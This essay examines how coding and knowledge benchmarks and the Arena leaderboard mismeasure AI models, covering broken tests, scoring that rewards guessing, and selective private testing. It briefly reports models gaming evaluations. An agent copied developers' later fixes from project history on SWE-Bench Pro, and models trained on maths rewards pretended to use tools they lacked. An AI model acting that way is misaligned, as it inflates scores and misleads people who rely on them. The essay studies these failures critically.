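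Unfamiliar names might make a project harder to read, whether or not the reader has seen it before. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its pass rate stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder, but the evidence is weak because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had cut the pass rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have lost four or five of them, which is close to what random variation could mask.

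Some of the lost points may also have been deserved. Knowing Django well is a skill, and a company with a Django website will benefit if its coding agent has it. A company whose code has never been public should expect a score closer to the disguised one.

Scale AI, a data company, tests models on such code in its benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, which includes 276 tasks from the private code of start-ups. According to Morph, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% and 23.8%. We can't be sure that contamination explains the whole difference, because the private tasks may be harder and Scale did not run all models under the same limits.

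### The replacement had similar faults

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which can require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Scale expected these licences to discourage AI developers from training on the tasks. Scale also added lists of requirements and function names to the tasks, which should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

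*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published the day after the recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, analysed with Claude's help. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task was to let people register for a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address, so they never checked registration without one. Another test would fail an agent that wrote correct code. The developers of Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had at first made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied its tests from that period. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

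OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each suspect task, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they found 249, or 34.1%. The faults were of four main kinds:

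- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the prompt does not specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete repairs pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

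OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the closer reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter let through. Lenient tests are the fault most likely to have been missed, since a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Even among the suspect tasks, the engineers named low coverage as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4% of the benchmark versus 4.1%).

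Agents could also find some answers in SWE-Bench Pro, because their copy of each project included its full history, with the developers' later repair. An agent could search the history and copy the repair. Morph cites a March 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks. This has the same effect on the score as contamination, even if the model never saw the repair in training.

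In May 2026, Datacurve compared grading errors in SWE-Bench Pro and its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the language model may have misjudged some patches.

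Both auditors had something to gain. Datacurve was promoting DeepSWE, and OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. In an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, the agent rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. However, OpenAI's February audit produced evidence against its own GPT-5.2, and the tasks it criticised are public, so others can check its examples. The independent post had also reported lenient and impossible tests months before the July audit.

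Scale has since released a second version. According to Morph, it came out on 22 September 2026 with 642 public tasks, agents work on it offline, and Scale has not confirmed any of Datacurve's figures. Scale reports that the developers' repairs pass on all 642 tasks. That rules out some broken tests but not tests that are too narrow, because the developers' repair always uses the name the test checks for. The new set has only 89 fewer tasks than the old one, so unless Scale repaired many of the others, it disagrees with OpenAI about how many were broken.

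### Putting both errors into one formula

A benchmark score depends on how much of the work is correct and on both kinds of grading error:

observed pass rate = (share correct × rate at which correct work passes) + (share wrong × rate at which wrong work passes).

Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 patches and half of them are correct. The tests pass 85% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

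| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Wrong patches | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 575 | 425 | 1,000 |

The observed pass rate of 57.5% is only 7.5 points too high because the 75 correct patches that failed offset half of the 150 wrong ones that passed. But about 26% of the passing patches (150 of 575) are wrong, and anyone who merges the passing patches unread merges all 150 wrong ones. SWE-ABS's figure of nearly 20% is also the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it should not go into the formula as the rate at which wrong patches pass.

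Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards from the score:

share correct = (observed pass rate − rate at which wrong work passes) / (rate at which correct work passes − rate at which wrong work passes).

Here that gives (57.5 − 30) / (85 − 30), or 50%. The answer is sensitive to the error rates, which usually come from a small hand-checked sample. If wrong patches passed 20% of the time instead of 30%, the same score would mean that about 58% of the patches were correct.

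With Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, the same half-correct agent would score about 42%, and about 10% of its passing patches would be wrong. This assumes that the tests reject 24% of correct patches and accept 8.5% of wrong ones. Morph adds the two rates and concludes that the tests misgraded about a third of all attempts, which would be right only if both rates were shares of all attempts.

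The formula also shows how contamination can distort a comparison. If a second agent is also right half the time but remembers some of the names that narrow tests require, its correct patches might pass 95% of the time instead of 85%. It would score 62.5%, five percentage points more than the first agent, even though both were right equally often.

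## Checking whether the scoring rule rewards guessing

A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward wrong answers, depending on how many points each kind of answer earns. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer then scores the same as abstaining (declining to answer or saying "I don't know").

### Why guessing never lowers the score

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

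Under the usual scoring rule, all three guesses were sensible. An answer that is right with probability p earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while abstaining earns 0. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so it is worth about 0.003 points, and the model loses nothing if it is wrong. Abstaining can at best tie, when the guess has no chance at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as some answer would earn the point. Giving the model a search engine does not change the argument, because a guess is still worth more than an admission whenever the search fails.

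Lenient grading rewards guessing even more. Some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and these graders sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. If a grader passes one wrong answer in ten, even a guess with no chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, can reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

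### How common benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined how ten influential benchmarks score uncertainty. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, an agent that reports that it cannot fix a bug scores zero, the same as one that submits a harmful patch.

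The remaining benchmark, WildBench, has language models rate responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. They are told to give 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with faults such as hallucinations. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up one.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM's full collection includes tests that give credit for admitting uncertainty. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But that test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, and HELM lists its capabilities leaderboard first.

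A review from September 2026 found the same rule in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model that knows nothing can expect 25 points out of 100 by guessing at random, but would get none by abstaining on every question.

Whether a scoring rule rewards guessing matters only if scores affect how models behave. Two studies that Ravikumar reviews suggest they do, at least when developers also train on the benchmark. In one, researchers rewarded models for correct numerical answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, which involve no tools. The models then became more likely to pretend to use tools they did not have. The other study found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average across 20 sets of questions,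 although it compared only two pairs of models. Neither study tested whether a public leaderboard has the same effect by influencing which models developers release.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k, and abstention scores 0. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

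p − k(1 − p).

This is more than zero only if

p > k / (k + 1).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering improves the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 4 raises that threshold to 80%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making.

Ravikumar traces the threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on machine recognition. The American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have also used penalties for wrong answers. An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for a blank answer. If a wrong answer scores 0 and a blank scores 0.8, a candidate should again answer only when more than 80% sure.

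Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A answers everything, while model B abstains on 35.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 20 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | −100 | 15 |

Model A leads on accuracy, but B leads under both penalties. B gives five fewer right answers than A but also 30 fewer wrong ones, so it leads whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a sixth of a point. A buyer would prefer A only if they considered errors almost harmless.

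B's developer could still take first place on accuracy by making the model guess. If B answered its 35 remaining questions and got only six right, its accuracy would rise to 61%. The 29 additional wrong answers would lower its score with a penalty of 4 from 15 to −95.

Published rankings change in the same way. Ravikumar recalculated the SimpleQA scores of eight models from 2024. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38.2% right, but it abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only a quarter of the questions.

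### Tests that penalise errors

AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard from Artificial Analysis that tests knowledge, already applies a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, so its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports an accuracy of 39% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, the highest at the time, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5 did not get 61% of the questions right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and its index comes to about −10. The same calculation puts Grok 4's index close to zero.

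A high hallucination rate can also go with a good index. Live in the Future, a website, reports that GPT-5.5 set a new accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That works out at wrong answers to a little under 39% of all questions and an index of roughly 20. With a penalty of 4, the same answers would score far below zero. A penalty of 1 is evidently mild enough for a model with broad knowledge to do well while hardly ever abstaining. (All these figures are older than the leading models of autumn 2026.)

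Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used a penalty of 4 to compare three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. Such products rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The test ran in August 2026 as follows:

1. The researchers took 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each.
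2. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product and asked every question three times. They did not tell the products how they would score the answers.
3. Three language models from different companies graded each answer without knowing which product had written it, and the majority decided. They agreed unanimously 98.9% of the time.

The document turned out not to contain the answer to 18 questions, which the researchers kept as "canaries". A product that is supposed to answer from its documents should decline these questions, so any answer scored −4, even a correct one.

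| | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when it answered | Canaries answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – | −1.933 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy but fell to second place under the penalty. The three products were almost equally reliable when they answered, and differed mostly in how often they declined. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, apparently from what its model had learned in training. Many of those answers were right because the questions concerned public facts, but Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same habit to produce fabrications when the documents are private contracts or medical records. They did not test private documents of this kind.

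They also report that OpenAI's product leads at every penalty from 1 to 9, and that CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini between 4 and 9. Both findings depend on the canary rule. If correct answers to canaries had counted as correct, Gemini would have led with a penalty of 1 (0.938 to 0.929 for OpenAI) and stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai with a penalty of 9. The rule is reasonable for a buyer who wants answers only from the company's own documents, but less relevant to someone who just wants true answers.

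The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last of the three on the main score. OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance, and CustomGPT.ai and Gemini scored too close together to rank. By accident, only the prompts for OpenAI's and Gemini's products included instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's product still declined most often.

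### Telling the model the rule

If a model isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer, a test can measure its usual tendency to guess but not whether it adjusts to the stakes. Kalai and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 that each question should state the penalty and how confident the model should be before answering, and that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench should adopt this. They argue that separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because a developer whose model improves on one may lose points on all the other benchmarks.

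Their 2026 article tests the proposal with a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. On SimpleQA, with no rule stated, this lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, so a developer who competes on accuracy would have rejected the method. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

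When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the method raised all four models' scores. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but they used a different version there, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained. The experiment therefore does not show that a single method improves scores under every rule. The results also show that the models were overconfident, because with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better to abstain every time.

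Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get better abstention through the prompt alone. Their prompt asks the model how confident it is and gives it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also announces the payoffs: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". When abstention earns something, the bar becomes

(points for abstaining − points for a wrong answer) / (points for a right answer − points for a wrong answer),

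which is 1.4 / 2, or 70%.

Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess to see whether it had withheld answers that would have been wrong. On PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and gave 80.8% of its right ones. Of the answers it gave, 35.5% were wrong, compared with 53.3% when it had no special instructions.

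A simpler method, which keeps only the answers with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better than I-CALM with GPT-5 mini. With the same number of questions answered, 32.3% of its answers were wrong. I-CALM did better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. Of the I-CALM prompt's three parts, the announced payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. With I-CALM, only 64.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini still gave were right, below the 70% bar that the payoffs set for each answer.

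### Whether scoring can reduce hallucination

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that no scoring rule can fix hallucination, because hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer learns which pieces of text tend to occur together. They say it has no representation of what it knows, so where its training data is sparse, it continues the text with whatever sounds plausible. In their view, rewarding abstention would only teach it to produce "I don't know" after certain kinds of prompt, whether or not it could have answered.

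Their evidence comes from their earlier work on a "Licensing Oracle", a program separate from the model that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that the model and the oracle together gave no false answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This works only if the model tends to be more uncertain when it is wrong. The I-CALM results suggest that it does. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers but only 19% of its right ones, and the two figures would be about equal if abstention were unrelated to correctness. The overconfidence at high penalties shows that uncertainty is still far from a perfect guide to errors.

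The oracle's success shows that an external check can work where someone has a reliable store of facts on the subject, but it doesn't show that other remedies fail. Like any other remedy, an external checker needs a sensible scoring rule. On a benchmark that scores only accuracy, it would gain nothing for blocking errors and lose a point for each correct answer it blocked by mistake.

The two sides agree that some errors are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, will hallucinate even if that text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, such a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove more broadly that every possible model fails on some question. They list all possible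 models and all possible questions, and define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. But their proof counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a model could still avoid giving wrong answers by declining to answer. They also name scoring that rewards guessing as one of four sources of hallucination.

A more practical objection is that models have improved without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taught their models to abstain better through later training. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as customer complaints, though users may also prefer confident answers. Accuracy scoring makes such improvements less rewarding but does not prevent them.

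### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A leaderboard with one fixed penalty will therefore be too strict for some deployers and too lenient for others.

Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers largely solves this, because readers can then apply their own penalty for wrong answers. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking for a range of penalties. He shows that any sensible set of points for the three outcomes gives the same ranking as some single confidence threshold, so a range of thresholds covers every case. However, recalculated scores still describe how a model behaved under one set of instructions. The model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a higher penalty.

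Penalties also make errors in the answer key distort scores more. With a penalty of 4, a right answer that the grader marks wrong lowers the model's score by five points instead of one. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions overall and 57% of those on virology. Scores on such questions would mostly reflect luck under a strict penalty, so the key needs correcting first.

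### Too much abstention

A model that always abstains is useless, but in Ravikumar's recalculation of the SimpleQA scores, it would have scored 0 and beaten all eight real models, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 2. With a penalty of 2, the best real model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which abstained on 75% of the questions and got only 5.7% right. If errors really are that harmful, abstaining was the right policy for these models on these questions, but the ranking is weak evidence of which of them knows most.

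Telling a model to admit uncertainty can have a similar result. When Zong and colleagues asked models to reply "I don't know" if unsure, without saying how answers would be scored, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. The last two columns below show what GPT-5 mini's answers would score per 100 questions.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 |
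|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% | −6 | −162 |
| Say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 16 | −3 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 16 | −44 |

Zong and colleagues say the plain instruction causes excessive abstention, and GPT-5 mini did withhold more than half of its right answers under it. But with a penalty of 1, the plain instruction scores the same as I-CALM, and with a penalty of 4 it scores much better. So whether 29% is too few answers depends on how serious an error is.

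An average abstention rate can also hide differences between groups of users. For example, a model may decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than in English. This is justified if the model is less reliable in Swahili, but if it is equally reliable, Swahili speakers are losing correct answers for no good reason. Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention separately for each group, along with accuracy on the questions answered, and comparing questions of equal difficulty.

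This is easiest when each question has one short answer. A long report can contain 40 correct statements, two wrong ones and a warning about a third. Ravikumar leaves open how to score abstention in such work.

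## Judging rankings made from users' votes

Many requests, such as drafting a difficult email or planning a holiday, have no answer key. One way to compare AI systems on such work is to ask the people who made the requests which answer they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started a website for this in 2023 called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena, whose leaderboard is among the most cited in the field.

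### How votes become scores

A visitor types a request and gets two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, calling a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

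A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each competitor a strength and assumes that only the difference in strength affects who wins. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, write it as

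chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two strengths. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Pairs of models that the site shows more often get less weight per vote, so that the site's choice of pairs doesn't skew the result.

Arena publishes the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where the formula becomes

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

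A model with 1,500 points should therefore beat one with 1,400 points in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner, and lose the other 36%. With a lead of only 20 points, it should win 53%.

Chiang and colleagues describe a ranking rule in which a model's rank is one more than the number of models that are ahead of it and whose margins of error do not overlap with its own. Several models therefore often share a rank.

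### What a voter can check

Arena gives voters no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues chose paired votes because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024, they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single exchange.

A voter can easily see whether an answer is clear, polite and in the requested format, and can often try out a short program. Facts are harder to check, because someone who asks about a drug interaction without knowing the answer would have to look it up elsewhere, which the site doesn't require. Voting also has no fixed penalty for a wrong answer, unlike the scoring rules in the previous section.

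Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters. But a ranking can favour the less accurate model even if voters notice every mistake. In an invented example, model A is right 90% of the time and model B 80%, independently of each other. When both are right or both are wrong, voters choose B for its presentation 60% of the time. This happens on 74% of requests, which gives B 44.4% of all votes. Only B is right on another 8% of requests. If voters always choose the correct answer when only one is correct, B wins those too, for a total of 52.4%. B then ranks about 17 points above A, despite making twice as many mistakes.

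If voters can never tell which answer is right, B wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points. If voters checked answers better, B's lead in this example would shrink, but presentation would still decide the ranking because the two models are usually both right or both wrong.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low, considering what users said about them elsewhere. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected that style was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control. It adds a term for the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

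chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c × d)).

Here d is how much A's answer differs from B's in some feature of style, and c is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates c from the same votes as the strengths. The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, d starts from

(A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length),

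so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a small one (0.02). The program then puts all the features on a common scale.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, an advantage worth about 43 rating points.

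| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart. The top of the ranking barely changed, so style alone did not explain the leading models' high positions.

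Style control can remove credit that a model deserves. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are also more often right, and the correction would then attribute some of their quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

The correction estimates how people would vote if the answers had the same length and formatting, so it still measures preference, not correctness. Votes for a short, plain answer that is convincing but wrong still count in full. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusts for the number of emojis and for tone, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Neither set of features measures how confident an answer sounds, even though a voter who can't check a claim may take confidence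 as a sign that it is true.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models answered from web searches, and it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had briefly turned into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding terms like the one for length, but such corrections work only for influences that someone has thought to measure.

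### Picking the best of several versions

A developer finishing a model usually has several candidate versions. If it tests them all anonymously on Arena and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if every vote is honest.

Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one version has about a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 15 points too high. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so the highest-scoring version is about as likely as not to score at least 15 points too high. On average, its score is 15.4 points too high.

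| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 15-point gain in rating would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equal rival only from 50% to 52%, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much private testing developers did on Arena. They collected a random sample of Arena's comparisons between January and March 2025 and looked for models under code names. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test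 several versions.

They also tried this themselves by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with each other. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can submit the same model twice and keep the higher score benefits from this random variation. The margins were about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10 points if they were the usual 95% margins.

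Arena's case against the simulations was stronger. The size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary in quality, which Singh and colleagues assumed. Their paper also reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives the same result if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

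Arena adds that the excess disappears as new votes come in after release. Pooling the new votes with the old would reduce an excess of 15 points from 1,000 test votes to about 8 points after 1,000 new votes and 1.5 after 9,000. The score is therefore least reliable around launch, when the developer is most likely to advertise it.

New votes do not remove the other effect of testing many versions. If the versions really differ, the developer learns which one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins most votes may be the one with the longest or friendliest answers, and more votes will only confirm that people like it. (The next section covers a GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings.)

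Singh and colleagues also argue that developers can train on what they learn from the site. They estimate that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's comparisons and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

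Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not hold for human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models closely matches Arena's, but a model trained to do well on one may not gain as much on the other. The experiment does show that training on a leaderboard's requests can improve a score without much improvement elsewhere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

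Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena said its critics had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The critics' figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public, or 38.6% in total. Many of the critics worked for Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena. Cohere began the study after it thought the site was showing one of its models too rarely.

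### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

Selecting among private versions still produces a score for a model that people can use. In April 2025, however, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on the leaderboard based on votes for a different version from the one Meta released for download. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Arena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

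The ranked version's name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, gave some indication that it was special. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the rules as the site expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

The votes may have been good evidence of what people preferred. But a company that downloaded Maverick because of its rank would have got a model those voters had never seen, so it could not have used the score to judge even how much its own users would like the answers.

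### Arena's rules and customers in 2026

Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, version dated 30 April), address the Maverick problem for models listed on the leaderboard just before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks and give Arena access to it for at least 30 days.

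That version let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a model's behaviour, so a ranked model could still behave somewhat differently from the one a customer gets by default. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer version, leaves out this permission.

Both versions of the rules still let developers test several variants of a model in private. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant and shares the results only with the developer, who can withdraw a variant before the test ends. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. Arena hasn't specified that number in its rules, though it had proposed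 2,000 in its reply to Singh and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every private result and limiting each developer to a stated number of private versions, for example three at a time. If the versions were equally good and their scores had a 10-point error, a limit of three would reduce the expected excess in the best version's score from 15 points to about 8. Publishing all the results would let readers work out the excess themselves. Arena did adopt another of their suggestions, a public list of the models it has retired.

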